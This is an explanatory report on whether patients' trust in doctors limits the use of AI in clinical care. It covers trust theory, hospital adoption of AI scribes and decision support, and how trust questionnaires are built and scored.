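# Trust between doctor and patient as a limit on the use of AI in clinical care, and how to measure it

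## What trust in a doctor is and where AI enters the consultation

Trust between doctor and patient is the patient's willingness to rely for their health on someone whose work they mostly cannot check. *Trust in the Medical Profession* (Hall, Camacho and colleagues, 2002) describes it as critical to whether people seek care, reveal sensitive information, submit to treatment and follow advice. Most American hospitals now use artificial intelligence (AI) in software that writes up consultations, drafts replies to patients and estimates who is likely to get sicker. Many people argue that patients will accept this only as far as they trust a human doctor, and that trust therefore limits the use of AI in clinical care. Whether they are right depends partly on what trust is and partly on how much of the software patients notice.

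### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust in a doctor is the willing acceptance of vulnerability, in the belief that the doctor is competent and will act in the patient's interest. For example, a patient might agree to have her gallbladder removed because she believes this of her surgeon, even though she cannot read the scan or judge whether the operation is necessary, and will be unconscious while it happens. A patient who consents out of desperation, thinking the surgeon careless, is vulnerable but does not trust the surgeon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* explains that trusting someone also means leaving them some discretion, so the more one person monitors and constrains another, at least beyond some threshold, the less they trust them.

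Relying on a person or thing means depending on them to perform as expected, without the belief about goodwill that trust involves. During surgery, the patient relies on the ventilator. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by the reaction that fits a failure. Someone who merely relied can be disappointed, but only someone who trusted can feel betrayed. If the ventilator fails, the patient may be furious with the hospital, but the machine has not betrayed her. If she learns that the surgeon recommended surgery for the fee, she has grounds to feel betrayed even if the operation went perfectly.

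Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance. Baier's answer was goodwill. Others point to the trusted person's own interest in keeping the relationship going, or to a moral commitment, which makes better sense of trust in strangers: a patient wheeled into an emergency department has little reason to suppose that the surgeon on duty is fond of her, and some reason to suppose that the surgeon takes the job's obligations seriously. Defining trust by the belief that the doctor will act in the patient's interest leaves the motive open. (Whether a machine can be an object of trust at all, or only of reliance, is a separate dispute.)

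Trust is also usually limited to particular tasks. The gallbladder patient may trust her surgeon to operate but not to manage her diabetes. AI adds two tasks that a patient might or might not trust a doctor with: choosing software sensibly and catching its mistakes.

A patient's trust in a surgeon is different from the surgeon's trustworthiness, which means deserving trust whether or not anyone gives it. A patient may have excellent evidence for trusting a surgeon, such as qualifications and the word of other patients, and still have picked one who does careless work. She may also refuse a surgeon who is skilled and honest. A finding that patients trust a doctor or a piece of software is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the care is good.

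### What patients trust a doctor for, and whom else they trust

Hall and colleagues, who built a questionnaire on trust in doctors, started from five overlapping components of trust. Competence is making correct decisions, avoiding mistakes and dealing skilfully with people. Fidelity is caring about the patient's welfare and avoiding conflicts of interest. Honesty is telling the truth, and confidentiality is using sensitive information properly. Global trust is the part that does not break down into the other four, as when a patient has no worries about putting her life in a doctor's hands.

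The components of trust are hard to separate in people's answers. When Hall and colleagues interviewed 502 American adults by telephone in 1999, those who rated doctors highly on competence also tended to rate them highly on fidelity and honesty, so the answers seemed to measure one thing. Confidentiality was the exception. Most respondents worried little about it, and their worry was only weakly related to the rest of their trust. That may not hold now that some software records consultations and sends the audio to a company's servers. The components are still useful for studying AI because different tools put different ones at risk. A recording can affect trust in confidentiality, an undisclosed machine-written letter can affect trust in honesty, and a faulty risk score can affect trust in competence.

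Institutional trust is trust in a hospital, health system, profession or regulator, as distinct from trust in one doctor. Hall and colleagues compared trust in the profession with trust in one doctor by asking the same people matching questions about doctors in general and about their own doctor. On a scale from 11 to 55, trust averaged 33.5 for doctors in general and 42.7 for the respondent's own doctor. Part of the gap may arise because people tend to leave doctors they distrust, and part because people tend to believe their own doctor is better than average. Everyone in the sample had a regular doctor or other health professional whom they had seen at least twice, so the figures do not describe people who see a different clinician each time.

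Each kind of trust can influence the other. A patient meeting a doctor for the first time has little to judge by except her view of doctors and hospitals generally. Conversely, the sociologist Anthony Giddens held that people come to trust a system through its "flesh-and-blood" representatives. Goisauf, Cano Abadía and colleagues (2025) apply this point to AI in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI*. They treat persons, institutions and technology as separate objects of trust. The experts at their workshop wanted something fairly modest from the technology, confidence that it performs as expected, which is reliance in the terms above.

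### Four places where AI enters care

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) provide the best current figures on AI use in American hospitals in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. They analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, about 81% of which reported using some kind of AI. This figure does not show what share of consultations involve AI.

The most common tool is the ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note; 73% of hospitals reported using one. Mara Gordon, a family physician in New Jersey, describes the routine in NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026). Gordon asks the patient's permission, starts an app and puts the phone on the desk. The software records the conversation and tells the voices apart. After the visit, a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, turns the transcript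 into a note in the standard medical format. The patient sees a phone, hears a brief explanation and perhaps gets more eye contact, but does not see the draft, which can be badly wrong. One of Gordon's patients had metastatic cancer and refused to believe the diagnosis, and the scribe's note recorded that he had been misdiagnosed. Scribes also confuse "I do" with "I do not", which can reverse a patient's answer about a symptom such as chest pain.

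NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires clinicians to tell patients at the start of the session that they are using an AI scribe. Clinicians need not ask for explicit consent, but they must respect a refusal. The suggested script includes the assurance that the tool "does not make any decisions about your care". Clinicians are responsible for the accuracy of the record and must check every note. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns NHS organisations that they may also be liable for claims arising from AI products, particularly where they cannot delegate their duty of care. The law firm Ashfords notes in *AI‑enabled ambient scribing in the NHS* that there is little case law on liability for scribes. Patients' rights to the recording vary by country. NHS England says patients may request copies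 of the audio, although clinics may delete it once the clinician has approved the note. A Washington judge has ruled that patients there have no right to the recording, as the American Medical Association reported in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*.

Other paperwork tools are even less visible to patients. Richwine and colleagues found that 45% of hospitals used AI to suggest billing codes, 34% to write discharge summaries and 30% to prepare requests for an insurer's approval. A patient takes the discharge summary home but may not be able to tell from it whether the hospital used AI to write it.

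AI also drafts replies to messages that patients send their doctors through a hospital's online portal, and the doctor or a colleague edits and sends them. In the 2025 survey, 42% of hospitals generated portal messages with AI. The patient sees a message from her doctor, and the hospital decides whether to tell her that AI helped write it. UC San Diego Health, which started in spring 2023, adds a line stating that software generated part of the message and naming the physician who reviewed and edited it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?*. From this line, patients can see who is responsible for the content. Members of the health system's AI committee had debated whether they needed it, since doctors already use other shortcuts in writing and mentioning AI might worry patients. *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications*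 (2025) reports that hundreds of other institutions have since adopted the same tool without clear guidelines on telling patients.

Decision support is software that suggests a diagnosis, risk or treatment to a clinician, who makes the decision. It includes programs that warn of sepsis in hospital inpatients and programs that mark suspicious areas on a scan. Among the surveyed hospitals, 70% used AI to predict the course or risks of inpatients' illness, 55% to help interpret medical images and 41% to recommend treatments. Patients normally encounter the result only as a doctor's opinion or an extra test. The clinician is responsible for the decision, and patients seem to expect this. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, participants often described the physician as responsible for explaining and overseeing the AI's output. The hospital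 shares responsibility because it chose and deployed the software.

Patients use some chatbots directly, with no clinician in between. Some of these belong to the clinic, and 32% of hospitals reported one. *Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who had exchanged friendly messages about refills and an appointment with a clinic representative called Jennifer. When she arrived and asked to say hello, she learned that Jennifer was a chatbot. Other chatbots are general consumer products with no tie to any clinic. Hugo Campos, a patient advocate, used several of them when his elderly father developed a severe rash and the first available dermatology appointment was months away. He gave them his father's records and photographs of the rash. They suggested a possible link with his father's kidney disease, and the rash largely cleared before the appointment.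 This is a single case, reported by the person who managed it. Campos also took precautions that many users would not, comparing the chatbots' answers and writing to medical professionals. The patient sees everything a consumer chatbot produces, but no clinician has reviewed or signed it, so any checking falls to the patient or the family.

### Acceptance and adoption

Acceptance is a patient's willingness to receive care that involves an AI tool. Adoption is the actual use of the tool in care, by clinicians, health systems or patients. Proctor and colleagues made a similar distinction in their 2011 scheme for studying how new practices spread through health services. As *Ten years of implementation outcomes research* recounts it, acceptability is the perception that an innovation is agreeable or satisfactory, and adoption is "the intent, initial decision, or action to employ" it. That definition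 of adoption is looser than the one used here because it includes intent, so a hospital that plans to buy an AI scribe could count as adopting it before using it with any patients.

Patients decide whether to use a consumer chatbot, so acceptance and adoption nearly coincide, but somebody else decides whether to use the other tools. The share of American hospitals using generative AI rose from 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025, and the strongest predictors of AI use that Richwine and colleagues found were organisational. Hospitals in a larger system were more likely to have AI, and so were those with records software from Epic, the market leader, by about 20 percentage points. The analysis did not include patients' attitudes as a predictor, so it cannot rule out that they played some part. AI may also be unavailable to patients who would accept it, since hospitals in the most deprived areas were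 about six percentage points less likely to use it.

A tool can spread widely this way without patients knowing. In September 2024, when about 15,000 doctors and assistants at more than 150 health systems were using AI to draft replies to patients' portal messages, *That message from your doctor?* (2024) in The New York Times reported that many recipients did not know this. Officials at several of the health systems acknowledged that they did not tell patients. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults whether, to the best of their knowledge, any doctor or other provider had ever used AI in their care. Nearly half were not sure, according to Healthcare Dive. Patients who do not know whether AI is being used have neither accepted nor refused it, so their lack of complaints is weak evidence of acceptance.

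### One visit with all four tools

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman has become short of breath on the stairs. The night before her appointment, she describes the symptom to a chatbot, which lists possible heart and lung causes and suggests questions to ask. At the appointment, her doctor mentions the AI scribe, she says that is fine, and the doctor sets a phone on the desk to record the visit. While the doctor enters the findings, a program in the records system estimates a raised risk of heart failure and proposes a blood test. "I'd like to check your heart," the doctor says, and orders the test. Two days later, software drafts a message explaining that the result is normal, and the doctor reads it and sends it under the doctor's own name.

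The chatbot is the only tool the patient has used on her own, and she trusts the software itself, or perhaps the company behind it. She agreed to the scribe because she is counting on the doctor to correct the note and on the clinic to keep the recording safe. Her view of speech recognition probably mattered little. She has no attitude towards the risk program because she doesn't know it exists. She trusts the doctor's judgement and, knowingly or not, also relies on the hospital that selected the program and ought to have tested it. She thinks the doctor wrote the message.

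Now suppose the draft had misreported the blood test and the doctor had sent it after a glance. The software made an error, the doctor did not check for it, and the hospital may not have given the doctor time to. The patient would most likely blame the doctor, because the message carried only the doctor's name. If she then discovered that a program had written it, she might conclude that the tool was unreliable, that the doctor had not been fully honest with her, or that the hospital had put saving money ahead of her care. Each conclusion would lower her trust in something different, but a survey question about whether she trusts "AI in healthcare" would record the same lower score for all of them.

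## The argument that trust limits adoption, and the objections to it

The patient in that example agreed to the scribe because she was counting on her doctor to correct it. The argument that trust limits the adoption of AI generalises from cases like hers, in four steps:

1. Patients are vulnerable and mostly cannot judge the quality of their care.
2. They therefore depend on someone who has goodwill towards them and who answers for mistakes.
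3. AI has no goodwill and cannot answer for mistakes, so patients can rely on it but cannot trust it.
4. Patients will therefore accept AI only as far as a doctor they trust vouches for it.

The conclusion is a prediction about what patients will do, but the premises are about what patients need and what AI is. Even if the premises are true, the prediction needs its own evidence, because people regularly depend on things they cannot trust, such as ventilators.

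### Why patients cannot check for themselves

The standard economic account of why patients cannot check their care comes from Kenneth Arrow. *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963) traced nearly every unusual feature of the medical market to uncertainty. A patient cannot try out an operation before having it. People who buy bread every week learn which baker is good, but someone with a severe illness rarely gets enough attempts to learn from. Because recovery is unpredictable, a good result also proves little about the treatment. The doctor knows much more than the patient about what a treatment is likely to do. Carmakers also know more than drivers about building cars, but a driver can tell whether the car works, while a patient often cannot tell whether a treatment worked.

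Arrow imagined insurance against treatment failing. A patient who had it would not mind knowing less than the doctor, because she would in effect pay only for results. Without such insurance, Arrow argued, the patient relies on trust. She depends on a general belief in the doctor's ability instead of checking the work, and leaves many of the decisions to the doctor. Doctors in turn avoid appearing to maximise their income. "The very word, 'profit,' is a signal that denies the trust relations," Arrow wrote. If that is right, commercial software creates a difficulty even when it works well, because it brings a company that openly seeks profit into the consultation.

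One objection is that AI may narrow the gap in knowledge between doctor and patient. Arrow mentioned in a footnote that patients could protect themselves somewhat by paying for second opinions, and a chatbot supplies one for little or nothing. Campos and colleagues describe a shift in which information starts to flow from patients to doctors. But a patient whose chatbot disagrees with her doctor still has to decide which of them is right, and that takes the knowledge she lacked. Using the tools well also takes medical literacy and numeracy, as Campos and colleagues acknowledge, and the better versions cost money. The objection is strongest for people with long-term conditions, who get the repeated practice that Arrow thought severely ill patients lacked, and weakest for people who are unconscious or seriously ill for the first time.

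### Regulation as a substitute for goodwill

Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), analysed trust as leaving something one values in the care of another person, who needs some discretion over how to look after it and could use that discretion to do harm. The discretion has limits. For example, a babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted, however kind the intention. Patients cannot list in advance everything a doctor should do for their health, so they must leave the doctor some discretion. That discretion, together with their inability to check the work, explains why they need the doctor to want what is good for them. Baier (1997), in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, added that trust need not begin with a deliberate act of acceptance, so the account also covers patients who never had a choice of doctor.

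Baier also described how people manage once trust has gone. If someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, customers who no longer trust the shop may still buy there because they have nowhere else to go. They count on the shopkeeper's wish for profit to keep poisoners out.

In *Before and beyond trust* (2021), Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues argue that medical AI should start from reliance of roughly this kind. Patients can rely on a company that does not care about them if enforceable rules make its behaviour predictable and penalise its failures. On this view, asking the public to trust AI companies means asking people to make themselves vulnerable without evidence that the companies deserve it. Voluntary codes of ethics do not supply that evidence, since people who doubt a company will also doubt its promises. The paper discusses care.data, an English scheme of 2013 to reuse patients'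 primary care records for research and other purposes, which collapsed after people objected to commercial involvement and the loss of privacy. Policymakers often cite the scheme as a warning about losing public trust, but Kerasidou and colleagues argue that better publicity would not have helped because officials had not taken the objections seriously.

Arrow's account is consistent with this, because it includes a role for licensing as well as trust. A patient in an emergency department knows only that the surgeon on duty has a licence, and that is usually enough for the patient to accept treatment.

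Regulation can replace goodwill only where rules exist and can define in advance what doing the job properly means. In 2021, Kerasidou and colleagues reported that English law seemed to leave clinicians answerable for defects in AI while protecting the companies that made it. Even good rules can lag behind practice. Arrow noted that a medical licence guarantees training but not continued good performance as technology changes, and software can change much faster than a doctor. The case for goodwill is stronger for tasks that involve more discretion. For a narrow task such as transcribing a consultation, a regulator could set a maximum error rate and fine companies that exceed it, but no regulator can specify whether a particular frail patient should have another round of chemotherapy.

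### Reliable software without goodwill

Hatherley (2020) argues in *Limits of trust in medical AI* that AI can be reliable but not trustworthy. Hatherley's example is Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness and a GP who has supported him for 15 years. Hatherley says AI cannot supply the motive or the obligation found in this relationship. The GP takes Brendan's interests into account because they are Brendan's, whereas software has no motives. Brendan is also entitled to expect the GP to try to help, and can blame the GP for not trying. If software misses a fatal illness, people blame its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* concludes that talk of trusting AI is a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it.

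Some of the disagreement with Hatherley is over definitions. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, objects that at least one philosophical account of trust allows AI to be trustworthy. Some philosophers count relying on something while doing little to monitor or control it as trust. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, by an international panel of experts, defines trust in health AI as giving a system discretion over a particular task. By either standard, a doctor who signs an AI draft after a glance is trusting the software. But these definitions leave out goodwill, so they do not show that software has it.

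Whether patients mind that software lacks goodwill matters more for adoption than the definition of trust. In interviews for *Indecision on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, patients said they trusted professionals partly for their training and experience, such as having done "around 800 colonoscopies". Software can have a similar record, so if much of what patients call trust is confidence in competence, a well-tested tool could earn that part of it.

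Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, explain what a good record would consist of. A black box is a program whose inner workings no human can follow, and their example is a hypothetical one called dose-AI, which calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff have good reason to believe a dose, Durán and Jongsma argue, if dose-AI is a process that gives correct results most of the time. Several kinds of evidence bear on whether it is:

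- tests of its output against known solutions and experimental data
- checks that the results do not depend on quirks of the model
- its history of successes and failures in use
- the judgement of experts.

Explaining how the program works helps but is not enough, because the explanation typically comes from a second program, which staff would also need a reason to believe. Doctors are used to working without such explanations. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* points out that they gave aspirin for pain before anyone understood how it worked.

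Durán and Jongsma think humans should still decide how to act on a reliable result. Suppose an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. To be safe, one doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both accept the prediction, but choosing between their approaches takes a judgement about risk. Reliability can also vary from place to place. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, did not perform equally well in New York and Copenhagen. And only specialists can weigh the evidence that a tool is reliable. A patient is no better at assessing a validation study than an operation, so she still needs somebody to tell her that the tool works.

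### What a doctor's approval is worth

That somebody is usually a doctor. Hatherley expects AI to have little effect on trust as long as it remains a tool like a stethoscope, because patients will still trust the doctor to judge its output. This changes if AI becomes better than doctors at diagnosis and prognosis. Doctors would then have a duty to defer to it, and patients would be relying on software through a doctor who adds little.

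Sparrow and Hatherley (2020) argue in *High hopes for "Deep Medicine"?* that a doctor who checks the AI's results properly has less time for the patient, while one who takes them on faith gives the patient reason to wonder who is making the decisions. Patients already accept that doctors rely on other people's research, but Sparrow and Hatherley expect reliance on AI to disturb them more, because diagnosis is central to what people think a doctor does. This is conjecture, as the paper offers no data on how patients react.

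When Hatherley wrote, very few studies had compared AI and doctors on the same test data. The evidence is now much better. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, Topol (2026), a cardiologist and probably the best-known advocate of medical AI, cites two trials. In a randomised trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists using AI detected about 30% more breast cancers than those without it. In a trial at 15 clinics in Nairobi, a tool that advised clinicians reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment. Clinicians used the AI in both trials, so the results support AI as a tool for doctors, but they do not show whether patients would have accepted it without a clinician.

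A hospital or regulator might vouch for AI in place of the patient's own doctor. Hatherley's argument doesn't rule this out, because it covers only trust between people. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* refers to philosophical arguments that institutions can deserve trust and not just reliance. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, 86% of patients trusted health care institutions, although about half had little or no familiarity with AI.

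However, institutional trust may depend on doctors if Giddens was right that people come to trust a system through its representatives. One man interviewed for *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* talked about the skilled people at his current hospital after listing the treatment he had received at three others. A hospital that replaced many encounters with staff with software might keep its current patients' trust for years, but it would have fewer chances to earn new patients' trust.

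The argument also assumes that patients have a doctor whose approval matters to them. Campos and colleagues point out that the traditional family doctor was already an outdated ideal for much of the twentieth century. They also cite survey findings that a majority expected more use of AI in diagnosis and treatment to reduce racial bias. A patient whose symptoms doctors have repeatedly dismissed may see software as an improvement and give a doctor's endorsement no weight. She may still reject AI, because if she distrusts the hospital she may well distrust the software it bought. A doctor's approval is probably a strong reason to accept AI only for patients who have a regular doctor they trust.

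### Whether AI will free time for patients

AI might also change how much patients trust their doctors. In the 2019 book *Deep Medicine*, Topol called restoring "the human touch" between patients and doctors the greatest opportunity AI offers, ahead of reducing errors or even curing cancer. Topol's 2026 essay explains how this might happen. Consultations are short, and doctors spend much of them typing. An AI scribe lets the doctor look at the patient, and other software can book scans, submit prescriptions and deal with insurers. Topol reports that such systems already save clinicians time and reduce burnout.

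Sparrow and Hatherley doubt that patients will get the time AI saves doctors. For-profit clinics have a financial reason to fill it with more appointments, and public clinics, under budget pressure and with people waiting for care, can reasonably aim to see more patients. Managers can also measure minutes per patient more easily than they can measure care. Electronic records are a precedent, since they made data quicker to enter and led health systems to demand more of it.

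Topol accepts that administrators might use AI to make clinicians see more patients, and calls on clinicians to resist. Sparrow and Hatherley answer that American doctors failed to stop either managed care in the 1990s or bad electronic records in the 2000s. They expect AI to weaken doctors further by making some of their skills redundant and letting managers monitor them. Hatherley extends this argument in *Data over dialogue* (2023) and concludes that AI is more likely to damage trust, empathy and communication between clinicians and patients than to improve them.

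One of Sparrow and Hatherley's supporting points is weaker now than when they made it. In 2020 they thought that extracting meaning from real consultations, with their accents, colloquialisms and body language, was still very difficult, so people would have to keep supplying AI with data. Five years later, most American hospitals had ambient scribes, which write the notes, though they make mistakes. This doesn't undermine the economic argument and may even strengthen it, because a clinic can fill the time a scribe saves with more appointments. A health system could test the argument by checking whether appointments became longer or only more numerous after scribes arrived.

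### An invented example of accuracy and trust

Topol and his critics disagree, in effect, about whether AI will make patients more or less willing to follow a doctor's advice. This matters even if AI improves the advice. Suppose, for illustration, that doctors' advice is right 80% of the time and that patients follow it 70% of the time. Then 56% of patients (0.80 × 0.70) follow right advice. If an AI tool raises accuracy to 88% but makes some patients uneasy, so that only 66% follow the advice they get, that share rises to about 58% (0.88 × 0.66). Accuracy has improved by eight points, but the share of patients who follow right advice has risen by only about two.

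The gain disappears if the share of patients who follow their doctor's advice falls to about 64% (0.56 ÷ 0.88). That would happen if the tool deterred about one in eleven of the patients who would otherwise have followed the advice.

| Invented scenario | Advice is right | Patients follow advice | Patients follow right advice | Patients follow wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 80% | 70% | 56% | 14% |
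| Tool, some patients uneasy | 88% | 66% | 58% | 8% |
| Tool, break-even point | 88% | 64% | 56% | 8% |
| Tool that patients never notice | 88% | 70% | 62% | 8% |
| Tool that also frees time and builds trust | 88% | 75% | 66% | 9% |

The calculation assumes that patients are equally likely to follow right and wrong advice, that right advice is worth the same to everyone who follows it, that wrong advice does no harm, and that only the tool changes how many patients follow advice. The assumption about harm makes a large difference. If following wrong advice did as much harm as following right advice did good, the tool would be worth having until the share of patients who follow advice fell to about 55%, because it reduces the number who follow wrong advice. If patients had calibrated trust, meaning trust that rises and falls with the actual reliability of the advice, they would follow advice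 more often as it improved.

A tool that patients never notice scores better in the table than one that makes them uneasy, which gives clinics a motive not to tell patients about AI, whether or not that is ethical. Hospitals may also adopt a tool that fails the test, because they can measure how accurately a program reads scans but may never learn whether patients took their tablets. Low trust can therefore reduce the benefit of AI without reducing its adoption.

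### Three claims about how trust limits AI

People who say that trust limits AI may mean that trust slows adoption, confines AI to work under a doctor, or permanently rules out some uses. Different observations would refute each claim.

*Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* argues that a lack of trust slows adoption. The American regulator had cleared 1,016 AI devices by September 2024, yet hesitancy about routine use persisted, and the article attributes much of this to doubts about the tools and their makers. The claim is common but often vague. Of the 33 papers in the review *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare*, 19 discussed trust and several called it necessary for effective adoption, but none explicitly defined it. The claim would be false if hospitals with distrustful patients and staff adopted AI as fast as similar hospitals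 with trusting ones, or if raising trust did not speed up adoption. The rapid spread of generative AI through American hospitals suggests that any effect of distrust was weak, but it does not refute the claim, because adoption might have been even faster with more trust.

The four-step argument, if sound, supports the claim that trust confines AI to roles under a doctor. Refuting that claim would require finding many patients who chose AI with no doctor involved for an important decision, such as whether to start a new drug, when they could have seen a trusted doctor just as soon and as cheaply. Chatbot use by people who cannot get an appointment, like Campos's father, is weaker evidence against it. A law requiring a doctor's signature on every AI recommendation would not confirm the claim, because it would keep AI under doctors whatever patients thought.

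The claim that trust permanently rules out some uses of AI can be a prediction or a moral judgement. For example, someone might predict that patients will never accept a machine telling them they are dying. That prediction would be false if patients came to accept this freely, knowing that it was a machine and having the option of a person. Anyone making such a prediction has to name the use in advance, because otherwise they could drop each use from the claim once patients accepted it.

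*The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”* argues on moral grounds that patients may justifiably expect mutual recognition, roughly that each party acknowledges the other as a person, and that an encounter with a chatbot lacks this. Topol reports that in 13 of 15 studies patients found chatbots' written replies more empathetic than clinicians'. This does not answer the objection that nobody is there to recognise the patient, however kind the words seem. Evidence that patients accept chatbots cannot refute it either, because patients may accept less than they are owed.

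## Questionnaires that measure trust in a doctor

Researchers usually measure patients' trust in their doctor by giving them a list of statements about the doctor, asking how far they agree with each, and adding up the answers. *Measuring trust in one's physician* (Weber, 2024) identified six key questionnaires of this kind. The Trust in Physician Scale and the Wake Forest Physician Trust Scale are the most relevant to this report.

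### The Trust in Physician Scale

Lynda Anderson and Robert Dedrick published the Trust in Physician Scale in 1990. *Trust in Physician Scale (TPS)* (2003), a review for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, describes how they built it. They wrote 25 statements after reading earlier questionnaires and interviewing patients and clinicians, then tried them on 160 veterans with type 2 diabetes at a clinic in North Carolina. They kept statements whose answers varied widely and correlated at 0.40 or more with the total score. They also dropped two that seemed to be about satisfaction or the results of treatment. They tested the remaining 11 statements on another 106 veterans.

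Halepian, Bou Saleh and colleagues (2018), in *Adherence to Insulin, Emotional Distress, and Trust in Physician*, give the wording of all eleven. In shortened form they are:

1. I doubt that my doctor cares about me as a person. (reversed)
2. My doctor usually puts my needs first.
3. I trust my doctor so much that I always try to follow the advice.
4. If my doctor says something, it must be true.
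5. I sometimes distrust my doctor's opinion and want another. (reversed)
6. I trust my doctor's judgement about my care.
7. My doctor does less than he or she should for my care. (reversed)
8. I trust my doctor to put my medical needs above everything else.
9. My doctor is well qualified to manage problems like mine.
10. I trust my doctor to tell me about a mistake in my treatment.
11. I sometimes worry that my doctor may not keep our discussions private. (reversed)

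Patients answer on a five-point scale from disagreement to agreement. The researcher averages the eleven answers and converts the average to a score from 0 to 100. Agreeing with a reversed statement lowers the score. The statements about mistakes and privacy are the most clearly relevant to AI. For *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust*, researchers in Utrecht adapted the whole questionnaire to doctors who use AI.

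### The Wake Forest scale and one patient's score

Hall's group, which compared trust in doctors generally with trust in people's own doctors, also built the Wake Forest scale. The group started with 78 statements based on its model of the components of trust (*Measuring patients' trust in their primary care providers*, 2002). After a pilot, it tested the best statements on a random national sample of 959 people and on 1,199 members of a health maintenance organisation, a type of American health insurance plan. The final scale has ten statements with five possible answers each, so totals run from 10 to 50.

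Ten statements take up a lot of an interview that also covers other subjects, so Dugan, Trachtenberg and Hall (2005) shortened the scale to five in *Development of abbreviated measures to assess patient trust in a physician*. They used telephone interviews with 1,117 American adults and a second sample of about a thousand members of a North Carolina health plan. The short form includes statements on competence, fidelity, honesty and global trust.

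Suppose the breathless woman from the earlier example fills in the short form. She likes her doctor but found the appointment rushed. "Strongly agree" earns five points and "strongly disagree" earns one, except on the negative statement, where the researcher reverses the scoring.

| Statement, shortened | Her answer | Points before reversal | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor sometimes puts convenience before my medical needs | Agree | 4 | 2 |
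| The doctor is extremely thorough and careful | Agree | 4 | 4 |
| I completely trust the doctor's decisions about treatment | Agree | 4 | 4 |
| The doctor is totally honest about my treatment options | Strongly agree | 5 | 5 |
| All in all, I trust the doctor completely | Agree | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | 21 | 19 |

The national average was 20.4 out of 25, with a standard deviation of 3.1, so her 19 is about half a standard deviation below average. A researcher who forgot the reversal would have placed her above average. The mistake is easy to make with translations of the ten-item scale, because the negative statements can be in different positions. They are second, third and eighth in the Dutch version in *Relationship between trust and patient involvement in medical decision-making*, but second, third and seventh in the Chinese version in *Relationship between self-care compliance, trust, and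 satisfaction among hypertensive patients in China*.

Another patient could also score 19 by strongly disagreeing that the doctor puts convenience first, disagreeing that the doctor is thorough, and agreeing with everything else. An AI tool that catches oversights might reassure this patient, who doubts the doctor's thoroughness, but do nothing for the breathless woman, who doubts her doctor's priorities. A study of AI should therefore report the answers to each statement as well as the total score. The short form also has no statement about confidentiality, so a clinic that used it to study an ambient scribe could miss patients' worries about the recording.

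Dugan and colleagues made a matching five-item form about doctors in general, on which the average score was only 15.0. Because the two forms look alike, respondents may not notice that the subject has changed. *The Effect of Three Key Administrative Errors on Patient Trust in Physicians*, a Japanese study, dealt with this by telling respondents to picture the doctor who treats their most troublesome disease, and later warning them that similar questions about doctors in general would follow.

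### Distrust of the health system

Institutional trust needs its own questionnaire. One common choice is the revised Health Care System Distrust Scale, which Shea and colleagues developed from focus groups. It has nine statements and totals from 9 to 45, with higher scores meaning more distrust. *Translation and Validation of the Korean Version* lists the statements. Four are about competence, such as whether the system makes too many mistakes and whether it gives excellent care. Five are about values: whether the system covers up mistakes, puts money before patients, lies for profit, experiments on people without their knowledge, and treats patients equally whatever their race. Researchers still use the scale, for example with emergency patients in *Patient Experience of Clinician Compassion Is Associated With Healthcare System Distrust*.

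Measuring distrust of competence separately from distrust of values can change a study's conclusion. In *Differences in the Patterns of Health Care System Distrust Between Blacks and Whites*, the quarter of participants with the most distrust of the health care system's values were more likely to be Black (odds ratio 2.60), after adjustment for income, health and access to care. The study found no significant racial difference in distrust of the system's competence. The odds ratio is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.03 to 6.58. If the pattern is real, evidence that an AI tool is accurate would do little to reassure patients who distrust a hospital because they think it cares more about money than about them.

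Newer scales cover more than one institution. In *Development and validation of the S-TIMHSS*, Meyer, Little and colleagues (2025) reduced a 38-item questionnaire on doctors, the health system and health policy to 18 items and tested the shorter version on 512 people. In *Pilot evaluation of the Health Organization and System Trustworthiness scale*, Anderson and Cintron (2025) tested a scale on 4,100 US residents that measures how trustworthy people think health systems are, rather than how trustworthy the systems actually are.

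### Reliability and validity

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results. One check is to ask the same people again. When Dugan and colleagues re-interviewed 306 members of the health plan after two months, their old and new scores correlated at 0.71, where 1 would mean that everybody kept exactly the same position relative to everybody else. Another check is internal consistency, meaning how closely the answers to different statements agree. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. Its standardised form depends only on the number of statements, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

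α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

The formula comes from splitting each answer into a part it shares with the other answers and noise specific to that statement. If each answer has a variance of 1, the shared part has variance r and the noise has variance 1 − r. When a researcher adds up k answers, the shared parts contribute k²·r to the variance of the total, while the noise contributes only k·(1 − r) because it partly cancels. Alpha is the fraction of the total variance that comes from the shared parts. With ten statements and an average correlation of 0.4, the shared parts contribute 40 and the noise 6, so alpha is 40/46, or about 0.87.

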